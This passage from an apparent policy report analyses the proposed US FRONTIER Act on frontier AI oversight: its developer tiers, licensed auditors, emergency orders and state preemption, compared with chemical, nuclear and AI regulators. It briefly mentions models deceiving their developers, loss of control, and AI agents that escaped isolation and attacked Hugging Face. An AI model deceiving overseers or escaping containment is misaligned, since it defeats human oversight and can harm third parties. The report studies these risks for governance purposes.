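OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also favours building on existing institutions, pointing to the government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and testing agreements with developers. These are advantages that a new agency would take years to match, but they are spread across several departments, and the testing centre has only a small share of them.

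### How the FRONTIER Act would work

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers.

Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, register with the government and hire an outsider each year to check its compliance. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

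A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It would have to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. Judging the framework itself matters because a company can comply fully with a weak one.

The two higher tiers apply only to laboratories with revenue, so one that spent billions on a powerful model and sold nothing would not need a framework or an audit. It would still have to report incidents, but nobody outside the laboratory would routinely check how it tried to prevent them.

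The bill's definition of an incident is better than California's. It covers any loss of control and any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt, as well as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the four triggers do not require harm. The agents that escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face would probably have met this definition, though the bill does not define "loss of control". *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to go further by adding rules on containing models.

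### An office created in a definition

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do most of this work. The July text creates the post in its definitions, in a single sentence that says the commerce secretary will appoint the holder. The rest of the bill gives the under secretary a long list of duties.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set minimum requirements for safety frameworks | 180 days after enactment |
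| Write rules for licensing and overseeing auditors | 180 days |
| Define which changes to a model or framework require new disclosures | 180 days |
| Set up confidential channels for reports on incidents and risks | 180 days |
| Review every incident report from a developer | Continuing |
| Review the rules on frameworks | Every year |
| Review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending | Every two years |
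| Report to Congress on incidents | Every year from January 2028 |

The under secretary would also license auditors, keep a public register of developers, settle disputes over redactions and advise on emergency orders. But the July bill does not set up an office, authorise a budget or allow higher than usual pay for specialists. Its only fees cover the cost of registering developers. The June draft gave the testing centre all of these things, but the July bill does not mention the centre.

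Critics of the bill argue that this would produce a weak office, and the bill's deadlines support their view. A new under secretary would have about six months to recruit staff and complete three sets of rules, each requiring public consultation, on subjects that few officials understand. EPA, which has an established staff, has already spent more than nine months on its latest chemical safety proposal.

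Critics also objected to the method of appointment, because the department's other under secretaries need the Senate's approval. Skipping that step would fill the post sooner, but the secretary could then choose someone who will not cause trouble, and the Commerce Department exists partly to help American companies grow.

The office's capacity would determine when, or whether, one of the bill's main powers took effect. Very large developers would have up to a year to hire a licensed auditor after the office licensed the first one with room to take on work. If the office wrote its rules in 180 days and issued a licence the same day, this duty could begin about 18 months after enactment. If it never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin.

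### Who checks the developers

Supporters see the bill's use of private auditors as a strength. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. King works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technology and markets, and likes that the bill does not write detailed technical standards into law. Auditors would propose their own methods, and the office could revoke an auditor's licence if its methods became obsolete.

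Safety groups accept outside checks but want the government to do more of the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a private market for these checks does not exist yet, so the government should provide them first and gradually hand them over to private providers. That order seems safer because so much of the July bill depends on the first licence. It would need far more public money than the testing centre has now, though the British institute shows that a government can do this work.

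Private auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the developer chooses and pays them. The bill requires auditors to show their independence and requires GAO to report on the market every year. But it also protects licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct. This protection may persuade firms to enter a risky business, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main check on auditors, and an overworked office would rarely use that threat.

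The auditors' standard is also hard to apply. Under it, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest auditors could disagree widely about the chance of a disaster and the value of a new medicine, and a developer would prefer the more optimistic auditor.

### Emergency orders and the gap below them

The bill would give its strongest power to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the release, development or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would only have to consult the under secretary first. Unlike a recall under the EU's AI Act, a suspension could clearly apply to a model that a company had never sold.

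In a typical case, an auditor who found such a danger would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order, without warning if there was no time to give one. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding of danger. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison.

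The timetable protects developers from an indefinite ban but leaves the government little time. A provisional order expires after 45 days at most. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the decision takes the full 30 days, the secretary has five days left to issue a final order. Once the provisional order expires, the secretary cannot issue another unless the facts are materially different. A department with few specialists could miss the deadline and lose its power to restrict a dangerous model.

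The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage improvised measures like the export letter to Anthropic, but giving up other options would be worthwhile only if the office could make the new procedure work.

The July text is weakest in cases that are serious but not yet emergencies. An auditor could recommend changes, and the developer would have to describe its planned response. The under secretary could order another assessment. But the bill does not clearly let anyone order the developer to make the changes. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* similarly complains that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

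Trahan's November revisions address both the missing office and this gap by providing for an Office of AI Security and corrective orders. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow. A corrective order would let the government require a repair before a danger became imminent, when repairs are cheaper and mistakes easier to reverse. Officials would also be less tempted to call something an emergency just to gain the power to act. A named office is an improvement on a definition, but it will need a budget and specialist pay to do the work set out in the July bill.

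### Calls for an independent agency

Some people would create a new agency rather than give oversight to an existing one. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an independent agency, and in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. Hawley and Blumenthal also proposed licensing under an independent body in 2023, but chose the Energy Department in 2025. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* also recommends a government licence for every frontier model, based on audits against standards from a neutral technical agency.

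The usual template for an AI agency is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, so the agency would not have to prove that it was dangerous. The agency would also have no duty to increase exports or help companies grow, which is the best reason to prefer it to the Commerce Department.

The comparison with reactor regulation is weaker on what the agency would check. Engineers can calculate how a reactor core behaves when it loses cooling water, even if they argue about the results, but there is no accepted way to show that a general-purpose model will not deceive its developer. An agency that had to judge every model on that basis might refuse nearly all of them, or approve nearly all after a long review. Developers also change their models much more often than utilities build reactors.

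The dismissals at the FTC and the nuclear regulator suggest that agency independence is less certain than it used to be. For now, an office in an existing department would provide much of what an independent agency is meant to provide, if the office had a statutory mission, its own funding and the power to order corrections. The case for a separate agency will grow stronger if the Commerce Department delays or softens decisions to help the industry, because better funding would not remove that conflict of interest.

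### Federal minimum or federal replacement

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A federal law can instead set a minimum, or floor, and let states demand more. For example, if Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, Illinois could still require them within 24 under a floor, but not under a law that replaced state rules.

President Trump tried to reduce state AI regulation without waiting for Congress. An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the administration also asked for legislation.

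For three years, the June draft would have blocked state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. These could include all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

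The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue under the federal law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the narrower wording.

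The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but the word "new" could be read to exempt laws that states have already passed. If Congress did not settle the point, a court would have to. The July clause is narrower than the June one but would last longer because it has no expiry date.

Its timing is a more serious problem. The July text sets no delay for the clause on state laws, but it gives large developers a year to publish a federal framework and the under secretary 180 days to set up incident reporting. If the clause covers existing laws, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53 before the federal duties begin. Congress could easily fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one is working.

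Industry's main argument for replacing state laws is that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules for the same model. OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would adopt the main parts of the three state laws and then preempt them, and a stronger testing centre would evaluate models. The bill's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

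The burden on developers is modest so far because the existing state laws are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same focus on published safety frameworks in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer can mostly comply by preparing one framework and meeting the shortest reporting deadline. The shortage of experts is a stronger reason for a federal system. Three state offices now need people who can judge the same incident, and one well-staffed federal office could do that better.

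Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other safety groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Senators from both parties were then preparing a safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor, meaning a minimum that states could exceed, and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wants to leave room for state safeguards. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, but the company said the wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

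The best evidence for a floor comes from the bills. The June draft took its 15-day deadline from California, and the July bill replaced it with the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois had chosen. Illinois also added audits before Congress did. If the July clause became law, later improvements of this kind would have to come from Congress, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that few AI bills have advanced far there.

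State laws are a less reliable backup than they seem, because states that copy one template can all miss the same incident, much as OSHA and EPA both missed ammonium nitrate. A federal floor is most useful if states use their freedom to try different rules. States can also restrict local experiments. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law stops cities from regulating AI.

A federal floor seems the better choice until the new office has shown it can do its job. Congress could then replace particular state duties, such as incident reporting, if the federal version worked at least as well. The June draft had another safeguard, an expiry date that would have restored the states' powers after three years unless Congress acted.

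Not all free-market groups oppose state action. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The disagreement with safety groups is mainly over what should happen when a developer has honestly published a framework that is too weak.

### Which committee would watch the office

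Congress also has to choose which of its committees should oversee frontier AI. The House Science Committee handled the bill on the testing centre, but under the FRONTIER Act, reports on emergency orders go to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and both chambers' Judiciary committees. Some members of Congress want a new committee for AI instead.

A dedicated committee could build expertise and keep asking about rare dangers after the public loses interest. That would have helped with offshore drilling before the Gulf spill. But older committees seldom give up jurisdiction. After the attacks of September 2001, both chambers gave committees responsibility for homeland security, yet the new department still had to answer to dozens of other committees. A new AI committee would help only if it took over authority from existing committees, including the power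 to send bills to the floor. Otherwise it would give opponents one more place to stop a bill.

### The state laws and the July bill on the five measures

| | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reports and modest fines | Strong in emergencies, weaker before them |
| Capacity | Best in New York, uncertain elsewhere | Poor without more money |
| Priority | Highest in New York | High in the office, less certain above it |
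| Fit | Good on frameworks, poor on near misses | Better on incidents, with gaps in coverage |
| Durability | High in state law, but open to preemption | Potentially high if Congress passes and funds it |

The states have enough authority to make developers disclose information, but none of the three state laws gives its oversight office a clear power to halt a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act does give that power, and its ordinary fines of up to $1 million a day could add up to far more than the states' penalties.

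New York provides best for *capacity*, because its office does not have to compete for the department's existing money. The federal bill requires much harder work and provides for it less well.

A new office in New York can give AI *priority* while its host agency supervises banks. Cal OES and the Illinois agency will have to keep their AI staff from being reassigned to floods and fires. A federal under secretary for AI security would not have that distraction, but the commerce secretary would make the emergency decisions and could find it awkward to stop a leading American product.

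*Fit* will get worse unless someone updates the thresholds as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, which helps only if they cover too many models. The section granting this power also mistakenly refers to lettered subsections of a numbered list.

A federal statute would be more durable than the orders and announcements that have shaped the testing centre. But Congress would still have to approve the centre's budget each year, so a permanent ban on stricter state rules could remain in force after the centre was no longer well funded.

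## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the arrangements for guarding against catastrophic harm is strong on all five measures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closest. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so it has no record to compare with the others.

| Arrangement | Authority | Capacity | Priority | Fit | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA and EPA on chemical accidents | Fairly strong: inspections and penalties | Weak: few specialist inspectors | Low at OSHA until a disaster | Mixed: good only for listed chemicals | Mixed: the core lasts, later additions do not |
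| Chemical Safety Board (CSB) | Weak: demands evidence, cannot order changes | Small: just over 40 staff | High: investigation is its only job | Good: looks beyond existing rules | Fairly high: Congress keeps funding it |
| Chemical plant security (CFATS) | Fairly strong until 2023, none since | Poor, then good, then cut | High: had its own division | Mixed: plants had to report themselves | Very low: it expired |
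| Select Agent Program | Strong: covers private laboratories | Modest: expert but overstretched | Uneven: security came before safety | Mixed: clear list, narrow reach | High: statute since 2002 |
| Conditions on research funding | Weak beyond grant recipients | Unproven: new review body | Uneven: changes with politics | Mixed: broad but vague | Low: executive orders |
| FTC | Moderate: must show likely injury | Weak: about 40 privacy staff in 2019 | Low: no duty on catastrophes | Poor: built for consumer harm | Mixed: old power, reversible orders |
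| European data protection authorities | Strong, but only over personal data | Limited: few experts on weapons | Low: privacy comes first | Poor: danger may involve no personal data | High in law, but firms can change regulator |
| NRC | Very strong: approval before operation | Good: expert, though slow to learn before 1979 | High, with growing pressure for speed | Good for expected accidents | High for the agency, lower for its independence |
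| Offshore safety bureau, 2011–2026 | Strong: permits and inspections | Mixed: more money, weak investigations | High until the merger | Better after the rules of 2010 | Low: rested on a departmental order |
| EU AI Office | Strong over models on the market | Small for the task | High in the safety team, less secure above it | Good, apart from the incident definition | Fairly high: repeal needs a new law |
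| US AI testing centre | None over developers | Weak: $10 million a year | Depends on the White House | Good for known dangers | Low: no statute |
| UK AI Security Institute | None over developers | Good: large technical staff | High within the institute | Broad, but poor for internal models | Low in law, better in practice |
| US state AI laws | Modest: reports and small fines | Best in New York | Highest in New York | Good on safety plans, poor on near misses | High unless Congress overrides them |

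Institutions rarely have both the authority to act on a danger and the staff to assess it. Before 2005, OSHA could penalise dangerous refineries but seldom had the staff to identify them. Britain's institute can find faults in a model but cannot make the developer fix them. Among the AI arrangements, only the EU's combines clear power over models with a technical staff, though a small one.

### Legal powers, money and staff

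A host's power to compel makes an addition more effective but does little to help it last. A statute without an end date helps more, as do supporters who would lose something if the arrangement ended. Statutes back the NRC, the Select Agent Program and the core chemical accident rules with the power to compel, and all three have lasted. But CFATS had the same backing and expired. The British institute has neither a statute nor the power to compel, yet it survived a change of government. NIH's guidelines on genetic research, which are only conditions on grants, have lasted fifty years.

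Such supporters can include former opponents. Mahoney and Thelen describe how German trade unions opposed a firm-run training system in the late nineteenth century, then came to defend it as more of their members qualified through it. Chemical companies defended CFATS for a similar reason, though without success.

A statute also protects only what it specifies. EPA attributes its 2017 and 2024 accident rules and its 2026 proposal at least partly to presidents' orders. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that every new version drew lawsuits, most of them still pending but dormant. The courts have therefore done little to settle how far an administration may tighten or loosen the rules.

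Institutions also tend to neglect added responsibilities that come without their own money and staff. According to a letter to OSHA from the CSB (2022), OSHA considered listing fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate in the late 1990s, more than a decade before the explosion at West, Texas, but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities".

A separate budget does not guarantee good work. CFATS had ample funds and its own division but started very slowly, and the Select Agent Program's dedicated inspectors neglected safety. The British institute has thrived without any legal protection for its budget. Ring-fencing is most useful as protection in case ministers later lose interest.

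### Hosts that promote or fund the industry

The Atomic Energy Commission is the clearest example of a host that let its promotional work compromise a safety duty. Other cases suggest a weaker link between promoting an industry and neglecting safety. OSHA had no industry to promote and still neglected refineries. The Commerce Department promotes American business but still sent the export letter to Anthropic, and NIH funds research but still halted tuberculosis projects.

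Hosts seem to prioritise whatever the politicians above them reward, as Biber's account would predict. A duty to promote an industry often leads those politicians to reward growth, so there is good reason to remove it. But an office without that duty can still face the same pressure if it answers to a minister or president who has one.

### Lists, investigators and end dates

Rules based on lists of hazards leave gaps that can last for decades. The Chemical Safety Board studied 167 serious accidents from 1980 to 2001 in which chemicals reacted out of control. ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. chemical safety board* (2002) reported the Board's conclusion that OSHA's standard missed many such hazards because it relied on a limited list of individual chemicals. The resulting recommendation to OSHA was still open in November 2022. By then the Board had investigated, or was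 investigating, 11 accidents of this kind, which had killed 28 people. The Board asked OSHA to add a formal procedure for updating the list to the standard. It also pointed to New Jersey, whose rules cover groups of chemicals that may become reactive when mixed.

A duty to update lists would help, but some failures involved hazards that were already listed. Anthrax was on the select agent list throughout the years when Dugway shipped live samples, and CFATS listed the ammonium nitrate that exploded in West, Texas. Abandoning lists can also leave rules vague, as in the 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens.

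A separate investigator is good at finding such gaps. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, explains in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* that OSHA and EPA mainly check whether a company broke a rule, while the Board also looks for causes that no rule covers.

The Board cannot close the gaps itself. After a fatal explosion during fireworks disposal, it asked EPA to add safety reviews to permits for such work. EPA declined, and the Board could only record the response as "unacceptable". But California accepted the Board's advice to let refinery workers stop unsafe work, and CDC and the Agriculture Department followed GAO's advice on select agents. An investigator can therefore bring about corrections if another body has the power to make them and a reason to follow the investigator's advice.

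CFATS is the only clear case of a temporary legal basis that lapsed through inaction, and Congress had renewed it several times before. Arrangements based on executive or departmental orders, such as the separate offshore bureaus, ended because someone acted to end them. An end date seriously weakens a statute, but a duty created by order is weaker still, because one official can end it at any time.

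### How well the theory predicted the changes

Ten episodes from the cases provide a rough test of Mahoney and Thelen's theory, which predicts the mode of change from the strength of vetoes and the discretion that existing rules allow.

| Episode | Vetoes | Discretion | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical accident duties, 1990 | Strong | High | Drift | Layering |
| OSHA's standard since 1992 | Strong | High | Drift | Drift |
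| Wider select agent controls, 2002 | Strong | Low | Layering | Layering |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Strong | Low | Layering | Layering |
| Split of the Atomic Energy Commission, 1974 | Strong | High | Drift | Displacement |
| Lapse of CFATS, 2023 | Strong | High | Drift | Expiry without replacement |
| The FTC's move into privacy | Weak | High | Conversion | Conversion |
| New mission for the US testing centre, 2025 | Weak | High | Conversion | Conversion |
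| Export letter to Anthropic, 2026 | Weak | High | Conversion | Conversion |
| Break-up of the offshore regulator, 2010 | Weak | High | Conversion | Displacement |

The theory is right in six of the ten cases. Both cases that combined strong vetoes with low discretion led to layering. High discretion went with drift or conversion in only four of eight cases. The strength of vetoes was a better guide than discretion, since weak vetoes always resulted in conversion or displacement, and strong vetoes resulted in layering or drift in four of six cases.

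Some cases do not fit the theory. In 1990 Congress added duties to agencies that already had wide discretion, because it wanted to direct how they used that discretion. In 1974 both the critics of nuclear power and a president who wanted faster licensing supported the split, so opponents had less power to block it than one would expect from the number of formal veto points. The theory also does not account for laws that expire.

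Six out of ten is weak support, because the entries depend on judgements made with the outcomes already known. Rating the vetoes of 1974 as weak, for example, would bring the theory closer to the result. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, argued that scholars lacked clear indicators for telling drift, conversion and layering apart. The export letter, for instance, could be classed as the conversion of an old power or as an ordinary, if aggressive, use of it.

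### When a new government inherits the rules

A rule can also survive a change of government and then serve someone else's purposes. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this danger for governments that use AI in their own administration. A successor who wants to abuse the system can break the rules openly or look for abuses that the inherited procedures will approve. In the basic version, the chance that one of these succeeds is:

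F = F₀ + (1 − F₀)(1 − e^(−μ)), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, x is the amount of administration that runs through the system, and s is how standardised its procedures are. η measures how easily insiders can exploit that standardisation, and μ₀ covers other openings. Clearer procedures and records lower F₀ by making open abuse easier to catch, but they also raise μ by helping insiders learn what will pass.

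Some invented numbers show how the balance can shift. Let μ₀ be zero and ηx be 0.1. If raising s from 1 to 2 lowers F₀ from 0.30 to 0.15, the total risk falls from 37 to 30 per cent. If raising s again to 4 lowers F₀ only to 0.12, the total risk rises to 41 per cent.

The model applies only loosely to agencies that regulate AI developers, because it depends on officials testing an automated review process many times. Elected governments are also entitled to change policy. Still, two cases partly resemble the model. The Trump administration has tried to use the FTC's old power over deception against state AI laws, and EPA now cites its duty to coordinate with OSHA as a reason to weaken its own rules. For frontier AI, the power to halt a model most needs protection against misuse, because a government could use it against a developer it disliked. Published criteria and quick access to a court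 would make that harder.

A programme can also benefit from what it inherits. Mahoney and Thelen cite Alan Jacobs's study of US Social Security, which President Franklin Roosevelt financed through contributions so that populists could not expand it recklessly. Decades later, this arrangement protected it from conservatives who wanted to cut it. The fees that New York will charge AI developers might give its new office some similar protection.

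### Where AI differs from the older hazards

AI changes much faster than chemical plants do. In 1990 Congress gave EPA three years to write its accident rules. EPA finished them in June 1996, and plants had three more years to comply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 appeared. Both models also improve when they have more time to work on an answer, a gain that a threshold based on training computation does not measure.

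Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Frontier companies change less often than frontier models, so this threshold should last longer. It would also cover risks that no single model creates, such as poor security around a valuable algorithm. But it would miss a small company that obtained a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by theft. Because AI changes quickly, there is a stronger case for legislators to put the host's powers and a duty to update thresholds in the law, and to leave technical details such as the numbers to the host.

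Capacity is less of a problem with AI because there are so few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier firms in the United States, whereas EPA's accident programme covers thousands of plants. A few dozen capable specialists could follow every frontier developer closely, which OSHA could never do with chemical plants. But each decision would affect a company of great economic and diplomatic importance, so pressure from politicians is likely to be stronger.

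Much of the expertise is inside AI developers. This weakens the usual argument that existing agencies already know the industry, and strengthens the argument for giving an institution that takes on AI risk its own technical staff. It also affects how legislators should write the rules, because developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if a duty applies only after they find one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn.

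Finally, AI has little accident history. The Chemical Safety Board could look for patterns in 167 accidents over two decades, while AI investigators have only a few serious incidents, most of them from 2026. Reports of near misses and independent investigations are therefore more valuable for AI than for chemicals. With so few accidents, it is also unreasonable to demand proof that a safety rule has already reduced them, as EPA now does with its own rules. The first catastrophe from frontier AI could be far larger than Texas City, so a host that learns mainly from disasters, as OSHA did, is a worse choice for AI than it was for refineries.

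### What this comparison cannot establish

The thirteen arrangements are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent of one another. Ten are American, and the same Congress and presidents shaped several of them. *Critical Junctures, Path Dependence and the Varieties of Federalism* argues that some federal systems favour layering and drift while others favour displacement and conversion, so the American pattern may not hold elsewhere. Layering does occur outside the United States, however, and Behnke and Kropp give it a large role in German federal reforms carried out in three steps over more than a decade.

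The cases are also well known, often because something exploded, leaked or expired. Agencies that took on a dangerous new task and did it well attract less attention, which probably makes adding tasks to existing agencies look worse than it is. The patterns were also drawn from the same cases used to test them, so they need to be checked against others.

There is also no record of how a new agency would have performed where none was created. A single chemical safety agency might have listed ammonium nitrate in 1992, or it might have lost its funding by 1996. The NRC case shows how one new regulator handled one hazard, but not what an alternative to each of the other hosts would have achieved.

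A broader survey would have different weaknesses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates how ready countries are for frontier AI risks, using publicly verifiable arrangements such as laws, institutions and incident reporting. This allows wider comparisons, but arrangements that look good on paper can fail in practice. For example, OSHA's standard would have rated well in 2004, the year before the Texas City refinery explosion.

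### Questions for judging a proposed host

Even with these limits, the cases suggest what to ask before giving an existing agency responsibility for frontier AI:

1. Can the host compel the company that trains the model, and what could the next government undo without a new law?
2. Who pays for the specialists, and can the host move them to other work?
3. What do politicians praise and blame the host for now?
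4. How much of its present work would help with the new hazard?
5. Who must update the scope of the rules, and how often?
6. Who can expose the host's mistakes, and who has to respond?

Suppose Congress considered asking a food and drug regulator to license AI models that can assist in biology. Such a regulator already approves products before sale and requires applicants to supply the evidence. But its powers over medicines would not clearly cover a general-purpose model, especially one that a developer used only internally. After *Loper Bright*, Congress would need to pass a new law, which could also authorize fees, reserve specialists' time for AI and give an outside body the right to investigate failures.

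The regulator's existing incentives would be harder to change. People blame it for harmful medicines and for delays to useful ones. Models that assist in biology may speed up the search for medicines, so the regulator would have a strong reason to value them. After a frightening incident, it might instead block harmless research, as happened with tuberculosis.

Its scientists could help judge whether a model's answers would enable someone to make a pathogen, but its licensing methods would be less useful. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that drugs take a long time to develop, and that a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. An AI developer, by contrast, can change a model or connect it to new tools at any time. Models can also be dangerous in combination, like the chemicals on New Jersey's list. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples,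 a highly capable model lacks dangerous biological knowledge, but a weaker model has it. Each might pass a separate review, but together they could pose a serious threat.

The scope of the licence would cause the most trouble. Almost every general-purpose model can assist in biology, so the regulator would license nearly all of them while understanding only one of their dangers. A narrower rule covering only models with dangerous biological abilities would discourage developers from testing for those abilities. If other agencies required their own licences to address cyberattacks and loss of control, developers could face the kind of deadlock that held up the Port of Oakland.

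A food and drug regulator would therefore be a poor choice to license these models, but a good source of advice on biological risks. Congress could require whichever office oversees the whole model to consult the regulator and to publish its reasons whenever it rejects the advice.
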